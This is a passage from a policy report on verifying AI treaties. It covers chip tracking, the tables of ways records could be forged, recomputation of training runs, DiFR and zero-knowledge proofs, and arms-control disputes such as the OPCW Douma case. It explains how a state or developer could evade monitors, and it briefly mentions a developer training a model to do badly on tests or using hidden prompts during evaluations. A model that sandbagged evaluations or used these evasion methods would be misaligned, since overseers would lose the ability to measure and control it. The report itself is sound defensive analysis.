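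These are sensible targets for a first test, but a 10% error is large for a treaty, as the figures above show. Lucid Computing itself calls the system "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and says that nobody has solved the problem of scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips. The number of devices is the hardest part, because someone has to confirm that each one is on the right cable.

Neither company seems to have published any test results by early December 2026. The closest thing to a negative result is a progress report by Amodo, which Lucid summarises. The report found that the algorithms for recomputation had advanced well but that almost everything needed to deploy them had not. It rated the physical security of the equipment, the security of the recomputation servers and checks on tap installation as "not on track", and found that attacks on recomputation systems had not begun.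 Both companies want more investment in this field, so they have an interest in reporting gaps as well as progress.

### Chip-tracking legislation in the United States

The United States may soon require exported AI chips to be tracked. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee passed a version in March 2026. The bill would require the Commerce Department to set rules for tracking advanced AI chips after export, either by location or through inventory checks, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

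On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the bill and two others to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as calling this a significant endorsement. Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure will probably become law, but as of 5 December it had not.

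The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track the chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. His account appears in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Sputnik reported that three companies that wrote to Congress in support of tracking develop location technology and acknowledged that they would benefit.

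Nvidia has since taken some steps towards tracking its chips. On 30 November it said that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for American government audits. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

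The bill may be weaker than the word "tracking" suggests, because the Commerce Department could choose from several methods, and a location signal from the chip is only one of them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, writes that "periodic" inspections would satisfy the March version. Rehman has no legal background but is right that periodic inspections need not be random. A company that expected auditors every January could borrow chips for the week of the inspection. The March version also gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and someone would verify the licence before the chip could connect.

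All of this is export control. Unlike treaty verification, it would give the American government information about American chips in other countries but give China none about the chips in Virginia or Texas. Another of the three bills would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. Scher and Thiergart think export controls can make verification easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries. But if China fills the gap with its own chips, a growing part of its stock will have no American sales record, key or tracking software.

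### How each record could be forged

| Record | How it could mislead | Who could most easily do it | A useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records | A sale is missing, or the named buyer is a front | The maker or a reseller | Books of the factory and the memory suppliers |
| Serial numbers and counts | Copied labels on empty cases, or chips moved during the count | The host | A timed calculation on randomly chosen chips |
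| Seals and cameras | A staged scene, or work done outside the sealed area | The host | Power use in the same hall |
| Location replies | A key outside its chip answers | A host that can extract keys, or the maker | A visit to the chip |
| Attestation | A certified key with no chip behind it, or dishonest low-level software | The maker, its government, or a host that can extract keys | A network tap built by someone else |
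| Network taps | Traffic that avoids the tap, or a rigged tap | The host, or whoever built the tap | A second tap, and an inspection of the cables |
| Power monitors | A second power supply, or a rigged meter | The host, or whoever built the meter | Grid records and cooling equipment |

Generative AI helps a forger mainly by writing false records, such as invoices, repair logs and emails between employees who don't exist, all consistent with one another. A monitor should therefore give little weight to records that only the host has held. AI can't make a signal travel faster than light or reduce the electricity that 10,000 working chips need. It may help attackers find flaws in the software of a tap or a chip, which is a good reason to keep the critical parts small.

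A dishonest chipmaker could falsify the sales records, the location replies and the attestation, so a monitor that doubts the chipmaker should treat agreement among all three as little more than one piece of evidence. China would have this problem with American-made chips, and the United States with Chinese ones. In every large data centre on the other side, each would want at least one measurement from equipment it had built itself, such as a tap or a meter.

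## Evidence about training runs and models

Even if the chip counts, seals and power meters at a data centre together show that 20,000 chips were busy for three months, the monitor doesn't know what the chips computed. If the host says that they trained one particular model, the monitor needs a way to test this, but the host will want to keep the model, data and code secret.

### Checking one declared run

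Before training starts, the host publishes commitments to its training code, its data and the model's starting weights. During the run, it regularly saves a full copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and publishes the checkpoint's hash. The checkpoints divide the run into segments. For each segment, the monitor can test the claim that the committed code and data turn one checkpoint into the next.

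Once the hashes are public, the monitor picks segments at random. The host sends the code, data and checkpoints for those segments to a facility that both sides trust. Computers there check that the files match the hashes, repeat the training, compare the result with the host's later checkpoint, and send out only the verdict.

The monitor must choose which segments to check after the host has committed, because a host that already knew the choice would falsify only the other segments. The host also needs to know that the choice is random, since the monitor could otherwise ask for the segments that reveal most about the host's methods. Each side can therefore commit to a secret number, and once both have revealed their numbers, they use the sum to pick the segments.

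If a fraction *p* of the segments are false and the monitor checks *k* of them, its chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each check misses a false segment half the time, *p*/2 takes the place of *p*.

| Share of segments that are false | Segments checked | Chance of detection | Chance if each check misses half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 95% | 78% |
| 1% | 600 | 99.8% | 95% |
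| 0.1% | 300 | 26% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 95% | 78% |

The formula doesn't include the length of the run, so 300 checks work about as well on a long run as on a short one. But they are weak against a host that needs only one false segment. If one segment in 100,000 is false, 300 checks have a 0.3% chance of finding it, and the host could use that segment to splice in a better model trained elsewhere. The facility should therefore also measure how far the weights moved in every segment, which takes much less computation than repeating the training and would expose a sudden jump. If a host spread the jump over many segments, there would be enough false segments for random checks to work well.

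Shorter segments make the checks faster but require more storage. If a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about the size of Grok 4's, were cut into 100,000 segments, a facility with 1,000 H100 chips would need about three and a half hours to repeat one segment and six weeks to repeat 300. With 10,000 longer segments, the same 300 checks would take 14 months. One copy of the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model takes up 810 gigabytes, so saving a copy for each of 100,000 segments would take 81 petabytes. Including the running averages that guide each training update would make every copy several times larger.

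The host can store much less if the monitor makes its choices during training. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose keeping the weights from only the latest 100 or so steps, which would take 81 terabytes for a model of that size.

The trusted facility may be the hardest part to arrange. Scher and Thiergart call it "a tall order", because the host's most valuable files would go into a building where a rival helped choose the equipment. Baker and colleagues' list of infrastructure that still has to be built includes small clusters that both sides can physically secure.

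### Forged training histories

Well before governments took an interest, researchers proposed checking a training run by repeating parts of it. In *proof-of-learning*, a method from 2021, the trainer hands over checkpoints and a list of the data used between them, and the verifier repeats some of the intervals. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust to manage training data, suggested using this method to show that a developer had trained only on the trust's data. It noted that repeating every interval would amount to training the model again, and that companies might not want to reveal their checkpoints.

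Other researchers soon found ways to forge these records. A forger can start with a finished model, perhaps a stolen one, and work backwards, inventing checkpoints and adjusting the data until each step leads to the next. This can cost much less than real training.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a scheme, called proof-of-training-data, that makes such forgeries harder. The trainer commits in advance to a random seed, the number from which a program generates all its "random" choices, such as the model's starting weights. A forger working backwards from a finished model would have to arrive at exactly the starting weights that the seed produces, which is very hard.

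They also used the fact that models briefly memorise the data they have just trained on. A checkpoint should do slightly better on data from the segment just finished than on data it hasn't reached yet. If it does no better on the declared data, the trainer probably used other data. This test only requires running the model, so a monitor could check far more segments this way than by repeating the training. In their experiments, the procedures caught every attack known at the time from the proof-of-learning research.

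A memorisation test is better at showing that a trainer used the declared data than that it used no other data. Adding a few thousand documents about nerve agents might barely change the scores on the declared data. Repeating that segment of the training run could reveal the extra documents, but only if their effect is larger than the differences that honest training produces.

### Why honest results don't match exactly

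Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can affect the result. With three digits of precision, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. An AI chip adds billions of numbers in an order that depends on its design, its software and how many requests it is handling at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness switched off, and produced 80 different answers.

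In training, each step starts from the result of the previous one, so small differences can grow. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found that the errors in repeated training were small but increased with the length of the segment repeated, which is another reason to keep segments short. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), which used a secure processor to recheck a GPU's training steps, found that a verifier demanding an exact match would reject every honest run. The two results differed by a tiny amount on most steps, but by ten times more than usual on a few. A tolerance wide enough for those few steps would also let a cheat make small changes to the others without being detected.

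A tight tolerance would cause false accusations. If an honest segment has a 1% chance of failing, a compliant host that undergoes 300 checks has a 95% chance of failing at least one. To keep that chance below 5%, no more than about one honest segment in 6,000 could fail.

The best solution is to remove the differences. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that forcing the chips to add in a fixed order slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%. This is harder for very large models, because developers split each layer across several chips, and the existing settings for fixed-order sums between those chips reduce communication speed by 64% to 89%. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly how several generations of Nvidia chips round and add. In every test, their software exactly reproduced the chips' matrix multiplications,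 which make up most of a model's computation, on an ordinary processor. A monitor could use it to settle a dispute over a few operations without owning the same chip as the host, though ordinary processors are far too slow to repeat whole segments.

An exact match looked impractical in 2023 but now looks achievable for a host that plans for it. A treaty would have to require fixed-order arithmetic before the run, because nobody can add it to the records afterwards.

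### How DiFR checks a running model

For inference (using a finished model to produce answers), the DiFR method tolerates rounding differences by measuring their size. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The sampler adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the host and the monitor agree on a seed, the monitor knows which random numbers the host added.

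The monitor runs its own copy of the model on the host's text and compares the totals. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched. Rounding causes a mismatch only when the two leading tokens are nearly tied. For example, if the monitor's total is 12.31 for "treaty" and 12.30 for the host's choice, "agreement", the gap of 0.01 is harmless. A gap of 2.5 would suggest that the host ran a different model or changed the text. The monitor averages these gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is above a cut-off set from honest runs.

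Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the method could detect a provider that had secretly compressed a model's weights from 16 bits to 4 to save memory. With 300 tokens of output, detection scored above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Compressing only the model's working memory to 8 bits was a subtler change, and detecting it typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, which is still a small amount of text. Most of their cut-offs allowed at most 1% false alarms, but a 1% rate would still produce about three false alarms in 300 tests of an honest host.

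The method worked less well with mixed hardware. When the honest runs came from two types of Nvidia chip, the standard version could not reliably detect two small changes to a 30-billion-parameter model: a slight increase in the randomness of its answers and a bug that affected 1% of tokens. Giving more weight to rare large gaps restored good performance, as did using the same equipment as the host.

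In a second version, Activation-DiFR, the host also supplies a compressed record of the model's internal calculations. This version detected 4-bit compression from two tokens, but it shows only that the record fits the text. A host could write any text and then run the approved model over it to produce a matching record.

DiFR tests inference, not training. A monitor could use it to confirm that a set of chips spent the day running an approved model to answer questions. Amodo's pilot uses it as its recomputation method. Rounding leaves some slack that a host could use to hide a little extra work on the same chips, and DiFR can limit that slack but not remove it.

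### Whether the deployed model is the one evaluators tested

According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, proving which version of a model is running is technically feasible with current methods and commercially useful. The evaluators record a commitment to the weights they test, and the monitor then checks that the deployed system's weights match it. The monitor can do this through attestation, recomputation with DiFR or a cryptographic proof attached to each answer.

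A model can behave very differently with different instructions even if its weights are the same, so matching weights are not enough. A developer could use a hidden prompt to tell the model to refuse dangerous requests during the evaluation, then remove the prompt afterwards. The developer could also let the model reason for longer after deployment, or connect it to tools it lacked in the test. The commitment therefore has to cover the prompts, settings and tools as well as the weights.

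A mismatch may also be an honest mistake. Karvonen and colleagues mention that some companies served versions of the Chinese model Kimi K2 that were only 61% to 72% similar to a reference version in how they used tools. Anthropic once had a bug in its service that seriously degraded Claude's answers and went undetected for weeks. A treaty body would need to give a host a chance to explain a failed check before treating it as cheating.

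### Proving that a memory has been wiped

A monitor might also want to know that a server contains nothing except the approved model. A proof of secure erasure works because a full memory has no room for anything else. The monitor fills the memory with random data that nobody can compress, then asks for randomly chosen pieces back.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. If the monitor tries to fill it with random data while the host keeps 8 gigabytes of a banned model there, a tenth of the random data won't fit. When the monitor asks for 100 random pieces, the host has about one chance in 38,000 of having all of them. The host could cheat by keeping the missing tenth on another machine, so the monitor has to disconnect the server's cables or demand answers faster than another machine could supply them. The monitor also has to fill the server's ordinary memory and disks, which have much more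 space to hide a model.

Wiping also protects the host. After repeating a training segment, the trusted facility could use the same procedure to prove that it had kept no copy of the host's files.

Amodo lists erasure proofs among the tools that some verification schemes need. These proofs can't show that a host has destroyed every copy of a model, because a copy could be kept on another device. The 810 gigabytes of weights in the earlier example would fit on a pocket-sized drive.

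### Zero-knowledge proofs and their cost

With a zero-knowledge proof, neither side needs the trusted facility. The host publishes a commitment to the weights, runs the model and computes a proof that those weights produced a given answer. The monitor can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

Such proofs used to be far too slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof of the much larger Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

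In November 2026, Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve, a provable inference prototype that handles Llama 4 Maverick at about 110 tokens a second on a single H100. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, a proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Producing proofs requires 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

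Proofs are too expensive for anyone to prove every answer. But a host could commit to all its answers and prove a random sample of one in a thousand, which would add 7% to 9% to its computing costs. If it had used an unapproved model for 1% of a million answers, the thousand proofs would almost certainly expose it.

Another limit of FlashProve is that by default each proof covers only one token, the model's top choice after a given passage (Solberg 2026, *Sable*). An optional setting covers every token of a stored answer, but with a looser test that doesn't check the random choices in sampling and still passes an answer that someone has cut short. Proving one token is enough for a multiple-choice test, though. An evaluator could certify a model's answers to 1,000 such questions, each with a passage of 1,024 tokens, in under three hours on one H100. Certifying a test in which the model spends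 days on a software project would be much harder.

Solberg's own system, Sable, covers a whole answer, including the sampling. Proving 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model took 92.5 seconds, 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and cost about 6 cents. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public.

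Both systems prove computations by a version of the model that uses whole numbers, because rounding makes ordinary AI arithmetic hard to prove. This version's top-ranked token matched the original's in 86% of positions with Sable and 91% to 93% with FlashProve. A host would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to its users for the proofs to describe the model they use.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids this by checking random samples of the original arithmetic, with an allowance for rounding. The default settings let a provider falsify just under half of the computation in every answer without being caught. Lowering that limit to 10% makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Song argues that common forms of cheating, such as switching to a cheaper model, falsify far more than half. But a state trying to cheat would look for a less common form that stayed below the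 limit, so a treaty would need the stricter setting.

States would also have to trust the software. The FlashProve team used the proof-checking language Lean to verify the protocol, but Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't guarantee that its paper, the Lean version and the running code match. Experts from each side would have to compare the three before relying on the proofs.

### Proofs about training

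Proving training is much harder. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training runs are long and often random, and that each step depends on the state left by the previous one. In the best result that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite, proving one step of fine-tuning took about 250 seconds, and that step adjusted only a small add-on to a 13-billion-parameter model. Proving a million steps at that speed would take about eight years.

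Other proofs take less computation but only establish facts about the finished model, not how the host made it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes one that certifies how well a committed checkpoint performs on inputs chosen by an auditor. The computation it needs doesn't depend on the length of the training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) timed proofs about trained checkpoints, using 512-token challenges. They took from 16 seconds for the smallest model to 131 seconds for one with 13 billion parameters, plus roughly two minutes per billion parameters to commit to the weights.

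Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a whole frontier run can be proved if the monitor checks random samples. As in the basic scheme, the host commits to its code, data and starting weights, then publishes hashes of intermediate results at every step. Network taps must separately hash the traffic between servers, because otherwise the host could publish consistent records of a run that never took place on its chips. When the monitor challenges a step, the host repeats it on its own chips and proves in zero knowledge that randomly chosen calculations are correct and match both sets of hashes. The host's files never leave its building.

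They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million run, and that a working prototype is about three years away. Baker and colleagues had reported an estimate that proofs would make training about 500,000 times more expensive. The new figure is much lower mainly because the design proves only samples. They also list 13 unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover training across several data centres, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), or models like Llama 4 Maverick that use only some of their parameters at a time. Much of today's frontier training involves at least one of these.

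### The three approaches in a US-China paper

On 24 November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers Shih, Song and colleagues published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper on how their countries could check each other's AI commitments. They discuss how to turn broad goals into checkable claims. They divide the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they see as complementary.

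Inspections, audits and interviews fit most naturally under oversight. Zero-knowledge proofs are the clearest example of the proof-based approach. Network taps, power meters and chip attestation belong with infrastructure. Recomputation combines all three because it tests a mathematical claim in a special facility that people have to inspect.

The division is useful because the approaches fail for different reasons. For example, a corrupt inspector couldn't make a false proof pass. Shih and colleagues say that the methods vary in maturity and need more research, testing, and work with governments and industry before the two countries could agree on practical arrangements.

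### What an authentic training record leaves open

A host can prove everything about a declared run and still carry out another in secret. Song points out that a proof shows a provider has a valid record of a computation, but not which chip did what. Baker and colleagues therefore separate checks on declared uses of computing from the search for undeclared ones. Within a known data centre, the monitor can add up the computing that the verified jobs required and compare the total with what the chips could have done.

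If the verified jobs explain 95% of what the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example could do in 90 days, 4 × 10²⁵ operations remain unexplained. A host could also declare a deliberately wasteful job, finish it in less time than declared, and use the time saved for something else. The facility could help detect this too by repeating part of the job and measuring how long it really takes.

Even with perfect proof that the evaluator tested the right model, an evaluation can miss a dangerous ability. Suppose a model succeeds at designing a pathogen once in 200 attempts. An evaluator who tries 100 times has a 61% chance of never seeing it succeed, while users who try a million times would get about 5,000 successes. Better prompts, extra tools or a little more training can also bring out abilities that the evaluator didn't find, and a developer could train a model to do badly on tests. MIRI,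 where Scher and Thiergart did their work, says in its *Summary* (2026) that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

Finally, a host could comply with a compute limit that no longer achieves its purpose. Baker and colleagues caution that verifying a technical rule, such as a cap on training operations, doesn't show that the rule addresses the risk behind it. Epoch AI estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of language ability about every eight months. At that rate, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 1.6 × 10²⁴ within four years to prevent developers from reaching the same level of ability. A cluster of 5,000 H100s could perform that many operations in nine days, so monitors would have to watch far more sites.

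An agreement could instead restrict the research that produces better methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* argues that a lasting halt would have to cover algorithms and data as well as compute, and lists 28 possible ways to verify limits on research. How well these would work depends partly on how much computing the forbidden experiments need. An idea that a few researchers can test on a handful of chips may leave no training record worth checking, in which case the monitor would have to learn about it from the people involved.

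## Inspectors, insiders and disputed findings

A researcher who tells an international agency about a secret AI experiment gives it a lead, but the agency still has to persuade governments that don't know the researcher. Chemical weapons inspectors have faced this problem for years. They combine interviews with samples and documents, but a government that dislikes their conclusion can still attack the evidence or the inspectors. The best-documented dispute of this kind followed a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, investigated in two stages and finished almost five years later.

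### From samples and interviews to a finding

The first OPCW team had to decide whether someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, but had no authority to say who. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2019), the team gathered 129 samples, some from witnesses. In Douma, inspectors sealed each sample in front of Syrian officials and filmed the process. A Syrian representative later watched the OPCW's laboratory open and divide the samples. These steps were part of the chain of custody, the record of who held each sample and when. Outside laboratories analysed 44 of the samples.

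The team also interviewed 39 people, letting each tell the story freely before asking questions. It evaluated videos and photographs only if they still had their metadata, and it consulted toxicologists and engineers.

Chlorine gas soon disperses, so the chemists looked for what it leaves behind. Conifer wood contains a compound that turns into bornyl chloride on contact with hydrogen chloride, which forms as chlorine breaks down. Other poisons, such as phosgene, also release hydrogen chloride, so finding bornyl chloride in the wood did not prove that the gas was chlorine. The wood also contained trichlorophenol, which chlorine can produce and phosgene should not. Household bleach can produce it too, but the inspectors saw no sign of bleach. They concluded that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, and that it was probably chlorine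 gas. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

### The attack and the delayed visit

The attack took place on the evening of 7 April 2018, during a government offensive to retake Douma from rebels. Early reports online blamed chlorine, the nerve agent sarin, or both. Syria denied responsibility and accused a rebel group's media wing of faking the incident. On 10 April Russia vetoed an American proposal in the UN Security Council for a new investigation. On 14 April the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets, and the OPCW team entered Syria the same day.

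The team did not reach Douma for another week. The OPCW said at the time that an evacuation agreement barred Syrian forces from entering, and that Russian military police controlled security at the sites. On 18 April a UN security team went to assess the first two sites the inspectors planned to visit. It came under fire at one of them, and two people reportedly died. The inspectors made their first visit on 21 April.

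By then, local people had buried the dead, and many visitors had been able to reach one of the two gas cylinders. Some apartments were locked, and the Syrian officials with the inspectors said they had no authority to force the doors. When the OPCW asked about exhuming bodies, Syria set conditions, and the OPCW eventually dropped the idea. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack* notes that the inspectors saw signs of tampering. Although the security risk was real, the delay made the finding easier to dispute because nobody could show that the scene was undisturbed.

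Open-source investigators worked faster than the OPCW. In May 2018, Bellingcat's *What the OPCW-FFM Report on the Saraqib Chlorine Attack Tells Us* argued that evidence from a similar attack supported the theory that Syrian government forces were responsible. The OPCW published an interim report in July and its final report on 1 March 2019.

### The leaked assessment

In May 2019 the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group critical of Western policy on Syria, published a leaked internal assessment by the OPCW inspector Ian Henderson. He thought the cylinders at Douma had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. The official report had not mentioned his work. According to al-bab's *OPCW chief speaks about Douma leaked document* (2019), the group presented the leak as evidence that France, Britain and the United States had taken control of the OPCW.

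In July the OPCW opened an inquiry concerning the document published in May. In October a second former inspector, using the name Alex, told a panel of the OPCW's critics that the organisation had suppressed evidence. His supporters treated this as established fact for weeks before anyone could check it. al-bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* reports that WikiLeaks posted one email on 23 November and five more documents on 14 December. Some later accounts wrongly describe the July inquiry as a response to the autumn leaks.

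The OPCW published the inquiry's results in its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (February 2020). It said that the inspector who wrote the assessment had helped the team but was not a member of it, and had not seen the witness interviews, the laboratory results or the outside engineers' work. He had also given confidential files to two university professors without permission. He and a second inspector under investigation had refused to cooperate. The investigators did not find enough evidence to say who had leaked the assessment.

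In a *Note Verbal* (2020), Syria's Permanent Mission to the OPCW asked why the organisation had not addressed the content of the leaked documents. The OPCW replied that the inquiry was about a breach of confidentiality and had not assessed that content. This was a proper limit for a disciplinary inquiry, but it left the engineering argument unanswered. Russia had already taken advantage of the lack of an answer at a UN meeting it called in January 2020. Henderson said in a statement to that meeting that by July 2018 the team had serious misgivings about whether a chemical attack had happened, according to the United Nations (2020) summary.

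### Objections, replies and the 2023 attribution

The OPCW (2019) had already answered a long list of technical objections from Syria and Russia. Russia accepted that the cylinders might have contained chlorine but thought someone had staged the scene. A second OPCW team, with authority to identify those responsible, returned to many of the same points in its January 2023 report (OPCW, 2023).

| Objection | OPCW's reply in 2019 | What the second team found |
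|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories' results for chlorinated chemicals matched in only one of 33 samples | Each laboratory's findings are factual | Data from 70 samples, reviewed with a third laboratory, all fitted a release of chlorine gas |
| Traces of the explosive TNT suggest that a blast made the hole in one roof | TNT was in 20 samples, as expected after heavy fighting | The hole and the damage to the cylinder fitted a drop from the air |
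| Syrian helicopters fly above 2,000 metres, and a fall from there would have done more damage | Aircraft were outside the first team's mandate | A flight below 1,000 metres after sunset was feasible, and neither Syria nor Russia supplied flight data |
| Gas from a rooftop could not have killed people floors below | Too many factors were unknown to link the deaths to the amount of gas | Two independent models of the gas supported the witnesses' accounts |

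The first of the 2019 replies was poor because it did not explain why the laboratories differed. Other complaints were partly fair. The *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission*, written by critics, objects that the report merged all the witnesses into a single account and considered no competing explanation. The OPCW said it combined the statements to protect witnesses, but this made contradictions harder to examine. The second complaint goes too far, because the team had considered whether an explosive made one of the holes, and the summary of interviews included medical staff who said their patients' symptoms did not fit a chemical attack.

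The second team concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders, and that chlorine from one of them had killed 43 people, whom it could name. It also tested the theory that the scene had been staged. Concentrations of chlorinated chemicals were highest near the cylinders and fell with distance. Anyone faking this would have had to create the pattern in two buildings without knowing where inspectors would take samples. The team's experts also simulated almost 80,000 trajectories, and two outside institutions carried out drop tests.

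The case is strong, but it meets only the "reasonable grounds" standard and depends partly on flight observations from sources that the OPCW does not name. Syria never let the second team in. In 2021 it told the OPCW that the two cylinders, which it had promised to store safely, no longer existed. Russia had demanded an end to remote investigations (Shulgin (2020), *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A. V. Shulgin*). If a host can refuse entry to inspectors, it should not be able to dismiss their findings because they never visited.

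Bellingcat's early view of who was responsible matched the OPCW's later one, but the two were not fully independent because the OPCW's team also used open-source material. Open-source groups make mistakes too. The Courage Foundation's *Additional background information regarding the OPCW FFM investigation* says that in 2020 Bellingcat published a draft letter from the OPCW's director-general to a dissenting inspector and wrongly presented it as sent.

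### The 9M729 missile and secret evidence

Unlike the OPCW, the United States could not publish most of its reasoning when it accused Russia of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspections under it had ended in 2001, so the evidence came from American intelligence.

Joseph Rodgers of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, traces the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile. The United States raised its concerns with Moscow in 2013 and publicly accused Russia in July 2014. Russia at first denied that the missile existed. In 2017 it acknowledged the missile but said its range was legal. The United States did not publicly explain its accusation in detail until November 2018, more than four years after making it.

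Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, then explained that Russia had tested the missile in two ways. It had used a fixed launcher to fire the missile well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It had then used a mobile launcher to fire the same missile less than 500 kilometres. Each test looked legal, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

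In January 2019 Russia showed foreign officers the container and launcher of its 9M729 missile and gave the missile's range as 480 kilometres. American officials stayed away because a container can't show how far a missile flies. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty that August. In October 2025, Ukrainian officials told Reuters that Russia had fired 9M729 missiles at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres.

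Because the evidence was secret, Russia could say for years that there was no proof. The effect of this secrecy on allied governments is less clear, because they had received private briefings. NATO's foreign ministers declared Russia in breach within days of Coats's explanation, but Washington had already announced that it intended to leave the treaty.

### The Ukrainian laboratory claims

In the biological weapons case, the accuser, Russia, used the treaty's own procedures. The United States funds disease surveillance and safety work in Ukrainian laboratories. Russia claimed the laboratories were developing weapons, and in March 2022 a Russian general said one American aim was probably to create agents that infect particular ethnic groups.

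The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors who could have checked Russia's allegations. Any member can call a formal consultative meeting, and Russia did so in June 2022. Members met in August and September but reached no conclusion. In November Russia asked the Security Council for an investigation. Only Russia and China voted for the proposal, while three Council members voted against it and ten abstained.

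The procedure gave a weak accusation months of official attention, but the vote also showed how few governments were willing to support the accusation. The American agency that ran the programme published fact sheets and videos, but Rodgers thinks these were less convincing because the agency was defending itself without the backing of an influential third party. Russia's dirty-bomb claim that autumn was easier to answer because international inspectors could visit the sites Russia named.

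Rodgers suggests that future treaties should require members to raise concerns about disinformation through an official channel, and could treat claims made elsewhere as a violation. Such a rule would not have stopped Russia from using the official channel. It might also punish a government that published a true accusation after private talks had stalled, as the talks over the 9M729 did.

### Whether disinformation prevented consequences

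In *Defending Weapons Inspections from the Effects of Disinformation*, written at Sandia National Laboratories in 2021, Mallory Stewart argues that false stories about Syria's chemical attacks reduced public outcry and gave governments an excuse to do nothing. She concedes that Russia's veto might have protected Syria anyway, but says the world has overcome such obstacles before, citing UN sanctions on North Korea. Russia and China voted for those sanctions, however, so the example gives her argument little support.

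A better test is to compare the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, with the OPCW, where it does not. Russia had blocked Security Council action over Syrian chemical weapons several times before Douma. In June 2018, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to create a team to identify those responsible. In April 2021, after Stewart's article appeared, they voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights over earlier attacks. Both bodies had access to the same false stories, so the veto explains much of the difference between them.

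The comparison doesn't show that disinformation had no effect. Thirty-four countries abstained in 2021, some of which may have welcomed the doubt it created, and the suspension was a mild penalty. But nobody has shown that a false story changed a particular government's vote, and Rodgers cautions that a story can go viral without changing policy. He reports that six of the ten most retweeted posts about Douma in one week came from supporters of Syria's president, yet he judges that the campaign's initial effect on public debate was small.

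A false story might still make a veto less embarrassing to cast. Like the liar's dividend, this would help a government that had already decided to protect an ally.

### Insiders as evidence in an AI agreement

Insiders can reveal what a visit would miss. After signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet Union disguised its weapons programme as medical research and staged tours for inspectors (Kerr, 2021, *Arms Control in Today's (Dis)Information Environment Part III*). Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected in 1989, revealed how large the programme was. An engineer could similarly tell an AI agency about an undeclared training run or an experiment that used too few chips to leave much of a trace.

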